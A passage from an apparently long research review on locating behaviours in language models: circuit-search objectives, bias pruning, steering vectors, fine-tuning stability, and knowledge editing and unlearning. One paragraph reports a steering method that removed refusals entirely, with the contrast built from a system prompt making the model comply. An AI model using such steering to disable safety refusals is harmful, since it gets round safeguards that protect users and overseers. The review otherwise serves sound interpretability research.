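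In Llama-2-7B, the search on bias alone ended with more bias (0.370) than the search that also had to protect perplexity (0.317), which could not happen if the search on bias were perfect. Dasu and colleagues suggest that the relation between the two measures is complex in this model. Whatever that relation is, the search on bias missed a better set, perhaps because the small networks predicted that set's score badly. Some of the difference between the columns may therefore come from search error rather than from the objectives.

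The weight ε is also hard to interpret. Dasu and colleagues capped perplexity and divided the result by the cap before adding it to the bias score. Halving the cap would double the weight of each point of perplexity below it, even with ε unchanged. An ε of 0.5 therefore doesn't mean that the two objectives matter equally in practice.

Dasu and colleagues compared their method with FASP, an earlier method by Zayed and colleagues that works more like a constraint. FASP tests heads one at a time, protects a fixed share that matter most for perplexity, and removes those among the rest that contribute most to bias. Dasu and colleagues' method did better on both measures in four of six models, and each method did better on one measure in the other two. FASP limits which heads a search may remove but not the damage from removing them together, so we can learn little from the comparison about how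 a true constraint on perplexity would perform.

Dasu and colleagues don't report which heads the three searches had in common, so although the scores show that the objective affects the pruned model, we can't tell whether protecting general ability replaced most of the selected heads or only a few. The experiment by Davies and colleagues is more informative here, although it concerns arithmetic.

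Other studies of bias generally search on bias alone. *Breaking Down Bias* (2025) locates heads and neurons by their contribution to racial disparities before pruning them. *Can We Locate and Prevent Stereotypes in LLMs?* (2026) describes earlier work that scored heads on stereotypes and checked general performance after masking those heads. Jahan (2026), in *Toward Localizing and Repairing Bias in Transformer Attention Heads*, also ranks heads without regard to general ability and measures perplexity afterwards.

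In Jahan's comparison of three rankings, any two shared 15 to 20 of their top 20 heads. This overlap doesn't show that bias and general ability depend on the same heads, because all three rankings use the same gradients on the same sentences about gender. The gradients also may not isolate bias, because they measure how strongly a head's attention affects the prediction of "he" or "she", averaged over both versions of a sentence. A head that matters equally for both pronouns can therefore rank as high as one that treats them differently.

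Jahan compared two ways of changing the selected heads in GPT-2. Setting the top 20 heads to zero reduced the gap between the probabilities of "he" and "she" from 15.3 to 10.5 percentage points, but raised perplexity from 71 to 96. Removing only four directions from each head's output, the ones that changed most when the pronoun changed, reduced the gap to 9.8 points and raised perplexity only to 76. Since the two sets of heads were nearly the same, most of the damage to general ability probably came from removing whole heads. A search that can only keep or remove whole heads may therefore find a conflict between two objectives that a search over directions could largely avoid.

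## What can be located when the objective is only partly specified

All the searches so far start from a quantity a researcher can write down, such as the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John". Many behaviours people want to locate aren't defined that precisely. A model is sycophantic if it tells users what they want to hear, but that could mean agreeing with an opinion, praising weak work or abandoning a right answer when the user objects. An agent that fails a long task may have gone wrong at any of a hundred steps.

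A partly specified objective can have three kinds of gap. The metric is unknown if researchers haven't agreed on a number to measure the behaviour. The contrast is unknown if they can't write a second prompt that removes the behaviour and changes nothing else. The range of inputs is unknown if they have some examples of the behaviour but can't tell whether those examples represent all the situations in which it occurs.

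### Comparing whole output distributions

If no pair of answers captures the behaviour, a researcher can compare the probabilities of every possible next token. KL divergence does this with the sum

KL = Σ P(v) · log(P(v) / Q(v))

where P(v) is the probability that the unaltered model gives to token v, and Q(v) is its probability after the patch. The sum is 0 if the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise.

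Hanna and colleagues point out that KL divergence applies to any task because it doesn't require specifying a right and a wrong answer. Conmy and colleagues note that, unlike a logit difference, it is never negative. It counts any difference between the circuit's output and the full model's as an error, so a circuit does not score better by leaving out the heads that oppose the right answer.

KL counts changes unrelated to the behaviour, a drawback Chen and colleagues also raised. In this invented example, the model has only three possible next tokens.

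| | "Mary" | "John" | "the" | Logit difference, Mary − John | KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered model | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.30 | 1.79 | 0 |
| Patch A | 0.30 | 0.05 | 0.65 | 1.79 | 0.25 |
| Patch B | 0.45 | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.59 | 0.08 |

Patch A makes a name less likely but doesn't affect the choice between the names. KL still scores it three times as high as patch B, which does affect that choice. Heimersheim and Nanda warn that KL tracks "lots of variation we may not care about". A search for sycophancy using KL could rank a component that makes the model more polite above one that makes it agree.

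A researcher using KL must still specify other parts of the objective, including the prompts, the replacement activations and, for a long answer, which tokens to compare. *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (2026) averages KL over a set of "output-relevant" token positions, and choosing that set means deciding where the behaviour appears. *S³martCirc* (Zheng, He and colleagues, 2027) combines KL with a second loss that rewards the right answer, so the user again has to supply an answer, as well as a weight for each loss.

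### Explaining a single answer

A researcher who doesn't know the range of inputs can still explain a model's answers one at a time. *Query Circuits* (Wu and Barez, 2026) looks for the edges that lead a model from a particular question to its answer.

They found that the usual faithfulness score f is unreliable for this purpose, because its denominator, the difference between the model's scores on the real and counterfactual prompts, can be tiny or even negative for a single prompt. They replaced it with normalised deviation faithfulness (NDF), which is equivalent to

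NDF = max(0, 1 − |1 − f|)

NDF is 1 if the circuit matches the model exactly, and falls by the same amount whether the circuit overshoots or undershoots. The table shows three multiple-choice questions about marketing. The metric is the probability of the right option minus the average probability of the wrong ones.

| Question | Full model | Model on the counterfactual | Circuit | f | NDF |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
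| 1 | −0.04 | −0.16 | 0.10 | 2.15 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.17 | 0.39 | 0.09 | 1.32 | 0.68 |
| 3 | 0.96 | 0.53 | −0.13 | −1.57 | 0 |

The model did better on question 2 when the counterfactual removed the question and left only the options. This makes the denominator of f negative, so a circuit that did worse than the model has an f above 1.

NDF stops a few extreme scores from dominating an average, but it still divides by the same difference. The circuit for question 1 missed the model's value by 0.14 and the one for question 3 missed it by 1.09, yet both score 0.

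Finding a good circuit from one prompt was also hard. On IOI in GPT-2 small, circuits of 1,000 edges found on single prompts recovered less than half of the model's performance on average, compared with about 65% for a circuit found on the whole dataset. Wu and Barez therefore had a language model write nine paraphrases of each question, found a circuit from each version with EAP-IG, and kept the circuit that scored best on the original question.

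They tested this on nine subjects from MMLU, a collection of exam questions, using a Llama model with 386,713 edges. The best of the ten circuits reached an average NDF of about 0.6 with 5,000 edges, or 1.3% of the model. A search on the original question alone needed about 200,000 edges (51.7%) to do as well. Averaging the edge scores over all ten versions didn't help.

Choosing the best of ten circuits using the same question that determines the final score favours lucky circuits. But luck explains only a small part of the result, because the best of ten random circuits of the same size scored only about 0.2 on the astronomy questions. There is also some evidence of a common mechanism. For one IOI prompt, Wu and Barez compared six circuits from the prompt and its variants with the circuit for the whole task. Each of the seven circuits had 500 edges, and 66 edges appeared in all of them.

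The test of necessity is less convincing. Removing the chosen circuit left a network with a low NDF, but so did removing the poorer circuits found by the other methods. The test therefore can't distinguish good circuits from poor ones.

Locating how a model answers a single question still requires a contrast, and different contrasts locate different things even if the question, model and metric are the same. Wu and Barez replaced the question with "Which is the most possible answer?" and kept the options, so their circuits contain edges that relate the question to the options. They point out that MIB instead changes the option labels, for example from letters to numbers, which mainly finds edges that match labels.

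### How much of the target the contrast supplies

Saadatinia, Razmara and colleagues (2026), in *CircuitSteer*, tested this dependence directly by keeping the target prompts fixed and changing only the contrast. Their method uses sparse autoencoder features at several layers. It draws an edge between features at two successive layers if both are active on the same prompt and their directions are similar. Each edge then gets the score

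share of target prompts with the edge − share of contrast prompts with the edge

The method keeps up to 30 of the highest-scoring edges and averages the directions of their features at each layer. Adding or subtracting these averages, called steering vectors, changes the model's behaviour. Saadatinia and colleagues tested the vectors by intervention but not the individual edges, so the edges are only correlations.

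The next table shows the results for Gemma-2-2B. Edge overlap and vector similarity compare each row with the original contrast. Vector similarity is the cosine of the angle between the two vectors, which is 1 when they point in the same direction. The last column shows how much steering reduced the probability of toxic text or of the sycophantic answer.

| Behaviour | Contrast prompts | Edge overlap | Vector similarity | Reduction |
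|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity | Original | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.167 |
| Toxicity | New sample of the same kind | 0.82 | 0.94 | 0.191 |
| Toxicity | Wikipedia text | 0.36 | 0.65 | 0.170 |
| Toxicity | General web text | 0.07 | 0.60 | 0.118 |
| Sycophancy | Original | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.070 |
| Sycophancy | New sample of the same kind | 0.20 | 0.45 | 0.014 |
| Sycophancy | Wikipedia text | 0.00 | 0.33 | 0.000 |
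| Sycophancy | General web text | 0.00 | 0.35 | 0.000 |

For toxicity, using unrelated web text as the contrast replaced nearly all the edges, but the steering vectors stayed fairly similar and still worked. The same contrast made the search fail for sycophancy. Saadatinia and colleagues explain that the sycophancy prompts are multiple-choice questions, so a contrast without that format can't isolate sycophancy.

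Suppose one edge responds to the multiple-choice format and appears in every target prompt, while another responds to sycophancy and appears in 60% of them. If the contrast is Wikipedia text, where neither edge appears, the format edge scores 1 and the sycophancy edge 0.6. If the contrast is multiple-choice questions, and the sycophancy edge appears in 20% of them, the format edge scores 0 and the sycophancy edge 0.4. With a contrast like Wikipedia text, format edges can fill all 30 places.

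Toxic prompts differ from almost any other text in the relevant way, so a crude contrast is enough. Sycophancy prompts contain many other regularities, and the contrast determines which of them cancel out. Matching the format of the target prompts may not be enough. The new sample of sycophancy contrasts had the right format but gave a reduction of 0.014, below the 0.02 that Saadatinia and colleagues treat as the smallest meaningful effect. When they redrew both target and contrast prompts at random, the reduction was 0.073, so the cause of the weak result is unclear.

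For refusal, they built a much closer contrast by running each harmful request with and without a system prompt that makes the model comply. They also recorded the features at the first generated token, where they expected refusal to be determined. Steering then reduced refusals from 89% to 0%. But building this contrast requires already knowing how to switch the behaviour off and roughly when it is determined.

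In *Beyond Patching*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) locate components without counterfactual prompts. They take 100 prompts for a task, with five paraphrases of each, compute the gradient of the task loss with respect to the model's weights, and average over the paraphrases to reduce the effect of wording. They then use a matrix decomposition to find the main directions that the gradients of different prompts share, and rank components by how much they contribute to those directions. On six tasks in GPT-2 small, this ranking did about as well as edge attribution. On IOI, its top ten heads all belong to the circuit that Wang and colleagues found by hand.

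However, although this method needs no counterfactual prompts, its task loss compares the right answer with a wrong one, so someone studying sycophancy would still have to say which answer is sycophantic. KL doesn't require naming answers, but it can't replace the task loss here because this method, like plain edge attribution, takes its gradients from the unaltered model, where KL's gradient is zero.

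### Corrections as labels

A person who corrects an agent identifies a failure without having to define a metric. *Human Interventions as Labels* (Zavattari, Tommasi and Prencipe, 2026) tested whether such corrections can help locate the cause of the failure. The agent saw a one-line request and a list of three items, and had to reply with an action or a question. The failure was asking an unnecessary question, such as "Which draft do you mean?" when only one draft fitted the request.

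The labels came from a rule that imitates a human supervisor and is given the item the request refers to. An independent person judged 60 episodes without seeing the rule's labels and agreed closely with them (κ = 0.90, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance).

At each layer, Zavattari and colleagues trained a linear classifier on the model's state at the last token of the prompt to distinguish episodes in which the agent asked unnecessarily from those in which it acted. This gave them a direction, and they then changed the state only along it. A mild change moved the state to the average for episodes in which the agent acted, and a strong change overshot that average by the distance between the two groups. They chose the layer and strength on training episodes and tested that choice once on new episodes.

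| Model | Layer | Questions turned into actions, strong dose | Mild dose | Random direction, mild dose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 28 of 36 | 97% | 20% | 0 of 74 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 21 of 26 | 83% | 12% | 0 of 76 |
| OLMo-3-7B | 21 of 32 | 72% | 20% | 0 of 79 |
| Mistral-Nemo-12B | 22 of 40 | 95% | 16% | 0 of 81 |
| Phi-4 | 22 of 40 | 100% | 75% | 0 of 24 |

The direction clearly affects the decision, but the high rates occur only with a larger change than the usual difference between asking and acting. The random directions are also a weak control, because the two groups barely differ along them, so the procedure hardly moves the state. As with the learned directions that Tanyel and Ayvaz studied, comparing the direction's effect with the effect of patching the whole state would help show how much of it the model produces by itself.

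A better control used the difference between a system prompt that told the agent always to ask and one that told it never to ask. With the mild dose along this direction, Gemma acted in all 76 cases where it would otherwise have asked a question, compared with 9 for the direction learned from corrections. Learning from corrections therefore located a place where the decision can be changed, but not the most effective direction there.

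A second classifier measured whether the model represented the request as ambiguous. In four of the five models, its output was nearly the same whether the agent asked or acted. Zavattari and colleagues changed the state along this second direction in two models, and the decision almost never changed. These models apparently represented the request as clear and asked anyway. In Phi-4, however, unnecessary questions came with greater internal uncertainty, so the same correction can indicate different causes in different models.

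Another test in Qwen applied the patch only when the two classifiers indicated that the request was clear and the agent was about to ask a question. Over three runs of 200 new episodes, failures fell from 86–95 to 16–24, whereas telling the agent not to ask unnecessary questions made the results slightly worse. Lasting edits were less reliable. Fine-tuning only the layers around the site met every criterion in Qwen but failed in three other models and in two of three runs on Phi-4. Two rules written in advance to predict the outcome both failed.

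The first failure chosen for study turned out to come from the software around the model and had no location in the weights. In 45–67% of episodes, agents asked a question, received the answer and asked it again. The software had left the agent's own earlier question out of the prompt, and the repetition stopped in both models that were retested with the question included. A correction shows that something went wrong, but the cause may lie outside the model.

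The corrections supplied part of the missing metric by marking which episodes were failures. The reply format supplied the rest. Each reply had to begin with either "ASK" or "ACTION", which made the decision measurable as a logit difference at one token. The contrast came from episodes in which the same model acted correctly on similar requests. Only 5 of 13 model families had enough episodes of both kinds. In a long task, a person may not correct a mistake until many steps later, and there may be no similar episode in which the agent succeeded.

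There is the least evidence about the range of inputs. The agent study used generated requests of one kind, and Wu and Barez explain each question separately. The clustering by Rai and colleagues can find groups among collected prompts, but not situations missing from the collection. A direct test would locate a failure using corrections from one group of users, then check whether the same site controls the failures that other users correct in different tasks.

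## Whether a location holds after the model is trained on a new objective

Developers keep training their models to add skills or facts, or to change how the models answer. A behaviour located in one version then has to be checked in the next. Whether the result still holds depends on whether a new search would select the same components, whether the old circuit still works with the new weights, and whether the model still shows the behaviour. These criteria can disagree. For example, if two heads can each do the same job, a search might select one before retraining and the other afterwards, even though both still work. A search might also select the same heads in both versions even though retraining has changed what they do.

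### An old circuit in a fine-tuned model

Prakash, Rott Shaham and colleagues (2024) gave an early and fairly optimistic answer in *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms*. In Llama-7B, they studied entity tracking, which is essentially the entity-binding task described earlier, with seven boxes. Their circuit has 72 attention heads in four groups. Some heads find the right box's position in the list, others pass that position to the last token, and a late group of "value fetchers" uses it to look up the object.

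They ran this circuit, unaltered, in three fine-tuned versions of the model, replacing the output of each head outside the circuit with that head's average output. The two versions trained on arithmetic were better at entity tracking, although none of the three had been trained on it.

| Model | Fine-tuned on | Accuracy, full model | Accuracy, Llama-7B circuit | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
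| Llama-7B | – | 0.66 | 0.66 | 1.00 |
| Vicuna-7B | Conversations | 0.67 | 0.65 | 0.97 |
| Goat-7B | Arithmetic, a few added weights | 0.82 | 0.73 | 0.89 |
| FLoat-7B | Arithmetic, all weights | 0.82 | 0.72 | 0.88 |

Random circuits of the same size had an accuracy of at most 0.01, so the old circuit clearly still works, but the faithfulness scores slightly overstate how well. Faithfulness here is the circuit's accuracy divided by the model's, so a circuit that hadn't improved at all would still have scored 0.66/0.82 = 0.80 in Goat. The circuit gained 7 percentage points and the full model gained 16, so more than half of the improvement depended on other heads.

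A new search in Goat found 175 heads in the same four groups. Prakash and colleagues describe this circuit as roughly a superset of the old one. It includes 54 of the 72 old heads in the same groups as before, while random groups of the same sizes would include about four. Prakash and colleagues don't report how many of the 72 would reappear in a second search on Llama-7B, so we can't tell whether fine-tuning accounts for the other 18.

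They also ran the Goat circuit in Llama-7B, where it reached 0.77 and beat the full model. They suspect that Llama-7B has heads that interfere with the right answer and that the Goat circuit leaves them out. With only the circuit's 175 heads active, the two models differ by 4 points (0.77 and 0.81), compared with 16 for the full models. If such heads exist, much of the gain from fine-tuning may have come from weakening them, and not only from strengthening the circuit.

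### Patching from one model into another

To find what caused the improvement, Prakash and colleagues patched one group of heads at a time from Goat into Llama-7B, as Asiaee later did with a specialist and its base model. Since both models run on the same prompt, any change in the answer must come from the difference in weights. Patching the value fetchers raised Llama-7B's accuracy to Goat's, and patching the heads that transmit the position also helped substantially.

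The two models must therefore still encode the information in compatible ways, which wasn't guaranteed. The value fetchers themselves may not have improved, because they come late in the network and may only pass on improvements made by earlier heads.

Copying weights instead of activations avoids this problem, because the copied head has to work with the receiving model's own inputs. Gupta, Zhang and Jin (*Many Biases, One Circuit*, 2026) did this for heads that make a model abandon a right answer when the user adds a cue such as "I think the answer is B". They copied the base model's query and output weights for these heads into its aligned version. The aligned version still abandoned right answers after such cues about as often as before, so the difference between the two versions doesn't lie in those weights.

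The heads located in one descendant of the base model also controlled the behaviour in another. Gupta and colleagues found eight such heads in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, then separately fine-tuned the base model on about 200 general assistant examples that contained no cues. In chat format, the tuned model gave in to cues at least as often as one fine-tuned on 939,000 examples. Patching the same eight heads reversed 54–73% of these switches, compared with at most 3% for random heads.

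In 12 of 13 tests, cues affected the models more after a final stage of reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good answers, than just before it. Gupta and colleagues swapped the attention patterns of the checkpoints from before and after this stage in six middle layers, directly below the lowest layer with a head that reads the cue. When the cue was a suggested answer, the swap moved each checkpoint's response 61–73% of the way to the other's.

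Some random sets of layers did equally well at first because they included the layer with the main head that writes the cue's effect. After Gupta and colleagues excluded such layers, all 20 new random sets in each of two model families moved less than 30% of the difference. Searching for what produces the behaviour can therefore lead to different layers than searching for what retraining changed.

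A component may also do less in a different version of a model because the earlier layers that supply its input have changed. *Same Targets, Different Computation* (2026) replaced the late layers of five base models with those of their instruction-tuned versions. In every pair, the instruction-tuned layers had more effect when they received input from their own model's earlier layers. The late layers of one maths model, however, worked almost regardless of which model supplied their input.

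### Counting the heads that remain

In *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting*, Rojas Nunez, Sawant and colleagues (2026) compared two ways of training Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on science questions. They first used supervised fine-tuning, which trains the model to imitate reference answers. They then trained the fine-tuned model further with reinforcement learning, which samples answers and rewards correct ones. In each version of the model, they used mask learning to find the attention heads that carry the answer to chemistry questions.

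| Version | Heads in its circuit | Base heads retained | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 297 (51.6%) | – | – |
| After supervised fine-tuning | 265 (46.0%) | 52% | 46% |
| After reinforcement learning | 296 (51.4%) | 68% | 51% |

The last column is my calculation. The model has 576 heads, so a random set of 265 would contain 265/576 = 46% of any given group of heads on average. One way to correct for this is

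corrected retention = (observed − chance) / (maximum − chance)

The maximum after supervised fine-tuning is 265/297 = 89%, because 265 heads can't include all 297. The corrected scores are 0.14 after supervised fine-tuning and 0.34 after reinforcement learning, where a random circuit scores 0 and the maximum for the circuit's size is 1. Reinforcement learning still scores higher, but both scores are much less impressive than the raw percentages.

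Rojas Nunez and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning preserves more of the base circuit, but they applied it to the fine-tuned model, whose circuit had only 52% of the base heads. Unless the search missed heads in that model, reinforcement learning must have restored at least 16% of the base circuit, or about 48 heads.

Repeating the search on one unchanged model would show how many heads the search tends to miss, but Rojas Nunez and colleagues don't report doing this. Their figures for retention during training end at 59.0% for supervised fine-tuning and 72.5% for reinforcement learning, instead of 52% and 68%. The 7-point discrepancy for supervised fine-tuning is slightly larger than its margin over chance. They also suggest that the circuit may be recovering when retention rises from 69.8% to 72.5% during reinforcement learning, although this rise amounts to about eight heads.

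The circuits' faithfulness was 1.02 in the base model, 1.04 after supervised fine-tuning and 1.12 after reinforcement learning. All three circuits did better than the full models they came from, which *Circuit Condensation* notes can happen when ablation removes distracting pathways. A score near 1 is less informative when the circuit contains half of all heads, unless randomly chosen halves score much lower.

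Another limitation is that the circuits meant to explain the forgetting were for chemistry questions, while the abilities at risk included commonsense reasoning, following instructions and writing code. Explaining why those abilities survived would require locating them too. The study also covers only one model, as Rojas Nunez and colleagues acknowledge.

### New facts in familiar text

Retraining might disturb a circuit less if the new data resemble the old. Mousavi, Alghisi and Riccardi (2026), in *What Does Loss Optimization Actually Teach, If Anything?*, tested this with continual pretraining, in which a model is trained further to predict the next word in ordinary documents. They took 9,171 Wikipedia pages from the data used to pretrain OLMo, an open model, and trained three models on up-to-date versions of those pages for ten epochs (passes through the data).

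The circuit analysis used the smallest model, a Llama with 1 billion parameters. Its original training data aren't public, so the match with pretraining is less certain than for OLMo. The analysis applied EAP-IG to prompts of the form "The name of the current head of state of France is", using 16 countries and swapping in another country for the counterfactual. It kept the 50,000 highest-scoring edges after each epoch.

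Mousavi and colleagues report that most of the original edges were gone after the first epoch and overlap with the base circuit kept falling. If both circuits have 50,000 edges, losing more than half of the original edges means an overlap below 0.33. Two random circuits of that size, drawn from the model's 386,713 edges, would have an overlap of about 0.07.

They conclude that training rewired the model's factual recall, but another of their tests complicates this, because the base circuit kept working in later checkpoints. They ran it in those checkpoints and counted how often the right token was among its top ten predictions. It did best in the last few epochs, after most of its edges had dropped out of the newly found circuits.

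With the standard training method, the model's score on questions about the updated pages rose from 30% to 40%, but its average on two general tests fell from 50% to 26%, about the level of guessing. The circuits concern only heads of state, so they can't show why the model lost general abilities.

The noise level is also uncertain. Mousavi and colleagues ran the analysis five times, and the logit differences varied by only about 10⁻⁷. This suggests that the runs repeated nearly the same calculation, so they don't show what results 16 other prompts would have given. Two of the labelled answers were also too recent for the model to learn from the new text. The researchers downloaded the pages on 2 January 2025, but Karol Nawrocki in Poland and Catherine Connolly in Ireland took office later that year.

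### Heads, edges and neurons

How much of a circuit seems to survive fine-tuning depends on whether researchers count its components or the edges between them. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Understanding Fine-Tuning Mechanisms of LLMs via Circuit Analysis*, objected that Prakash and colleagues had chosen a task the base model could already do. They instead fine-tuned models on arithmetic problems that the models had mostly failed, and found that edges changed at two to three times the rate of components. They take this to mean that fine-tuning builds new circuits by rewiring old components.

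Some of this difference would arise without any rewiring. A component stays in the circuit as long as one of its edges does, so it can lose 19 of 20 edges and still count as unchanged. Chen and colleagues' two IOI circuits, which came from the same model, also shared far more components than edges. Wang, Hu and colleagues tested how stable circuits were within one model when they altered 10–90% of the prompts, but they measured this on a different scale from the changes during training, so the two are hard to compare.

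Few single-neuron locations seem to hold after fine-tuning. *Targeted Neuron Modulation via Contrastive Pair Search* (2026) found that base and instruction-tuned models shared 8–29% of their 200 selected neurons, and concluded that fine-tuning replaces the circuit. However, *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* found that neuron circuits vary greatly even between examples of one task in one model. Neurons that appeared in the circuits of at least half of the examples typically made up only about 4% of each example's circuit.

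*Localizing Anchoring Pathways in Language Models* (Owusu, Wiegreffe and Feldman, 2026) studies anchoring, in which an irrelevant number in the prompt pulls the model's estimate towards it. Circuits for the base and instruction-tuned versions of a model shared 64–66% of their edges, while circuits for low and high irrelevant numbers within one version shared 66–71%. Instruction tuning therefore changed which edges were in the circuit only slightly more than switching between low and high numbers did.

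Transfer was more erratic. The table gives faithfulness for some of the circuits, each with 5% of the model's edges. "Other version" means that a circuit found in the instruction-tuned model was tested on the base model, or vice versa.

| Tested on | Own circuit | Same version, other number | Other version, same number | Other version, other number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen base, low number | 0.92 | 0.99 | 0.29 | 0.78 |
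| Qwen instruct, high number | 1.07 | 0.46 | 0.88 | 1.04 |
| Llama base, high number | 0.86 | 0.87 | 1.00 | 0.56 |
| Llama instruct, low number | 0.41 | 0.81 | 0.17 | 0.54 |

Owusu and colleagues cite the drop from 0.92 to 0.29 as a sign that instruction tuning changes which edges matter most. But retraining alone can't explain the pattern of results, because the instruction-tuned model's circuit for high numbers reached 0.78 on the same test, and in the second row a transfer within one version failed while both transfers from the other version succeeded. When Owusu and colleagues averaged over all circuit sizes, circuits from the other version scored 0.90–0.99, compared with 0.25–0.33 for random edges.

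### Separating retraining from search noise

As Méloux and colleagues and Bayat Makou and colleagues found, repeated searches on one unchanged model can return different circuits. A comparison between versions therefore needs several controls:

1. Repeat the search within each version, using fresh prompts and random seeds. The overlap between versions is evidence of change only if it is clearly lower than the overlap within them.
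2. Keep the search method and circuit size the same, and correct for chance. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, two search methods gave circuits for the same task with an overlap of 0.23, while one method's circuits for different tasks had an overlap of 0.56.
3. Use a prompt format that both versions can handle. Gupta and colleagues found that alignment seemed to make four models more susceptible to cues in chat format, but in plain text the increase disappeared or reversed in three of them.
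4. Run each circuit in both versions, along with random circuits of the same size and a circuit for another task.
5. Train another copy of the model for equally long without changing the behaviour much, to see how far training alone shifts the selection. Mousavi and colleagues' training with a penalty for departing from the base model comes close, since the small Llama's scores changed by only one or two points.

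If the method keeps every component above some score, the cut-off must also be equally strict in both versions of the model. *When Do Attention Circuits Form?* (2026) checked this across about 140,000 training steps by computing scores for a null distribution. The 99th percentile of these scores stayed between 1.45 and 2.08, so one cut-off was adequate throughout. The highest null score was unstable and would have made a poor cut-off.

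Suppose repeated searches have an overlap of 0.60 within the old version of the model and 0.58 within the new one. An overlap of 0.57 between versions would then give no sign of change. An overlap of 0.30 would show that the search now selects different components, but these might only be alternatives to the old ones if the old circuit still performed well in the new model. The case that the location had moved would be stronger if the new model still showed the behaviour, but the old circuit failed in it and ablating that circuit no longer affected the behaviour.

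## Whether a location found for one purpose serves another

A location can pass all of these controls and still be a poor place to intervene. Asiaee's adapters, for example, did no better in blocks chosen by patching than in random ones.

### Tracing a fact and editing it

Kevin Meng and colleagues used patching to decide where to edit. In their method, causal tracing, they corrupted the subject's name with noise, restored the clean activations of a few neighbouring layers, and measured how far the probability of the right answer recovered. On average, early to middle MLP layers had the largest effects. They therefore designed ROME to replace a fact by making a small calculated change to one MLP weight matrix in that range of layers.

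Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, checked this reasoning one fact at a time. They took 652 facts that GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, could complete correctly. For each fact and layer, they compared the tracing effect with ROME's success at inserting a false answer, measured by

rewrite score = (p after − p before) / (1 − p before)

where p is the probability of the false answer. An edit that raises p from 0.10 to 0.91 scores 0.9.

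At layer 6, which ROME edits by default in GPT-J, the correlation between tracing effect and rewrite score was slightly negative (−0.13), and at most other layers it was near zero. The edited layer explained 94.7% of the variation in rewrite scores, and adding the tracing effect raised this to 94.8%.

The 94.7% is less informative than it looks because ROME's average score was above 96% at every layer tested except the last. Most of the variation probably comes from that layer, which left little for tracing to explain. Hase and colleagues also tried four editing methods on five versions of the task, including erasing a fact and strengthening it. In these tests, the choice of layer explained 58.5% of the variation on average. This left much more for tracing to explain, but it added at most 3.2 percentage points. Tracing helped most when the editing task resembled causal tracing, with the model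 trained to give the right answer to a noised prompt.

Many layers may be able to store a given fact, and tracing finds the ones that do store it. An edit at another layer can override what those layers contribute. If so, a successful edit is weak evidence that a researcher has located the fact correctly, because edits at most other layers would have succeeded too.

### Parts that look up a fact

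In *Mechanistic Unlearning* (2024), Guo, Syed and colleagues argue that the kind of localisation matters. Causal tracing and attribution patching score components by their effect on the output. Guo and colleagues suspected that these scores favour components that turn a retrieved fact into an answer, so they looked for the earlier MLP layers that retrieve the fact.

For facts about athletes, they trained linear classifiers to predict an athlete's sport from the activations after each layer, and chose the layers where accuracy rose fastest. For more general facts, they first found the components that act directly on the answer, then the MLP layers that act through those components. They fine-tuned only the chosen parts of three models to give 16 or 64 athletes a different sport, and kept the number of trainable weights the same across the main localisation methods.

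Only the edits to lookup layers carried over meaningfully to multiple-choice questions, where their accuracy was more than 40 percentage points above that of the other methods. Retraining the edited models on the true sports of half the athletes brought back up to 63% of the old answers for the other half after edits guided by causal tracing, compared with about 20% after edits to the lookup layers. Guessing among three sports would give about 33%, so the 63% may not all be recovered knowledge.

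Another of their tests is partly circular. After edits guided by output effects, classifiers could still identify the original sport from early layers with almost 100% accuracy. Accuracy was much lower after edits to the lookup layers, but Guo and colleagues had chosen those layers using the same kind of classifier. The advantage of editing the lookup layers also depended on the task. When they changed every athlete in one sport to golf, most methods did about equally well.

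The results of Guo and colleagues don't contradict those of Hase and colleagues. Both groups tested whether an edit changed the answer and carried over to paraphrases, but Guo and colleagues also tested whether the edit still worked with a new question format and after further training. An edit at the wrong layer could pass the first two tests and fail these harder ones.

### Unlearning where the knowledge was planted

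Unlearning means removing specific knowledge from a trained model while keeping the rest. In *Does Localization Inform Unlearning?*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2025) first tested three existing localisation methods on questions about fictitious authors. Each method chose 10% of the vectors that MLP blocks can write into the residual stream. In both models, unlearning in a random 10% gave a better trade-off between forgetting and retention than unlearning in the chosen vectors.

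The methods might simply have chosen the wrong vectors, so Lee and colleagues ran a second experiment in which they controlled the location:

1. Fine-tune a model on the 90% of the questions that it should retain.
2. Choose 10% of the vectors at random and train only those on the remaining questions.
3. Unlearn those questions twice, once by changing only the planted vectors and once by changing an equal number of other vectors.

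Across four unlearning methods and two models, the average trade-off scores for the planted and the other vectors differed by at most 0.007. For one method in Llama-3.1-8B, the scores were 0.619 for the planted vectors and 0.625 for the others. None of the differences was statistically significant. Five runs per comparison can't rule out a small advantage, but a localisation error can't explain the result, because the researchers knew where the new training had taken place.

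Other comparisons with random choices gave similar results. In *CircuitKIT* (2026), fine-tuning the 30% of a model that a circuit search selected worked no better than fine-tuning a random 30%. The benefit came from freezing the other 70%. *Navigating by Old Maps* (2026) found that restricting training to located components changed the model's circuits more than unrestricted training did.

Lee and colleagues judged forgetting by the model's outputs, including how much of an answer it had to be given before it could complete the rest. Such tests can miss knowledge that the model no longer expresses but could recover. In *Intrinsic Test of Unlearning Using Parametric Knowledge Traces*, Hong, Yu and colleagues (2025) found that existing unlearning methods barely changed the vectors that encode a concept and mostly suppressed their use. Directly ablating those vectors removed the associated knowledge.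 Their test itself depends on localisation, because it requires identifying the right vectors.

### Personal data in known weights

If researchers judge one localisation method by the weights that another method selects, they measure only whether the two agree. Both could be wrong. Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues (2026), in *LACUNA*, avoid this circularity by choosing the weights before they train the model on the data. They did this at a larger scale than Lee and colleagues and for individual weights, using OLMo models with 1 billion and 7 billion parameters:

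1. Take 1,200 profiles of invented people and split them into six groups.
2. Give each group its own random 5% of the weights, excluding the input embeddings, the normalisation layers and the last two transformer layers.
3. Continue pretraining on a mixture of profiles, questions about them and ordinary text. Text about a group updates only that group's weights, while ordinary text updates all of them.
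4. Keep the people whose details the model can recall. Three groups supply the forget set and three the retain set.

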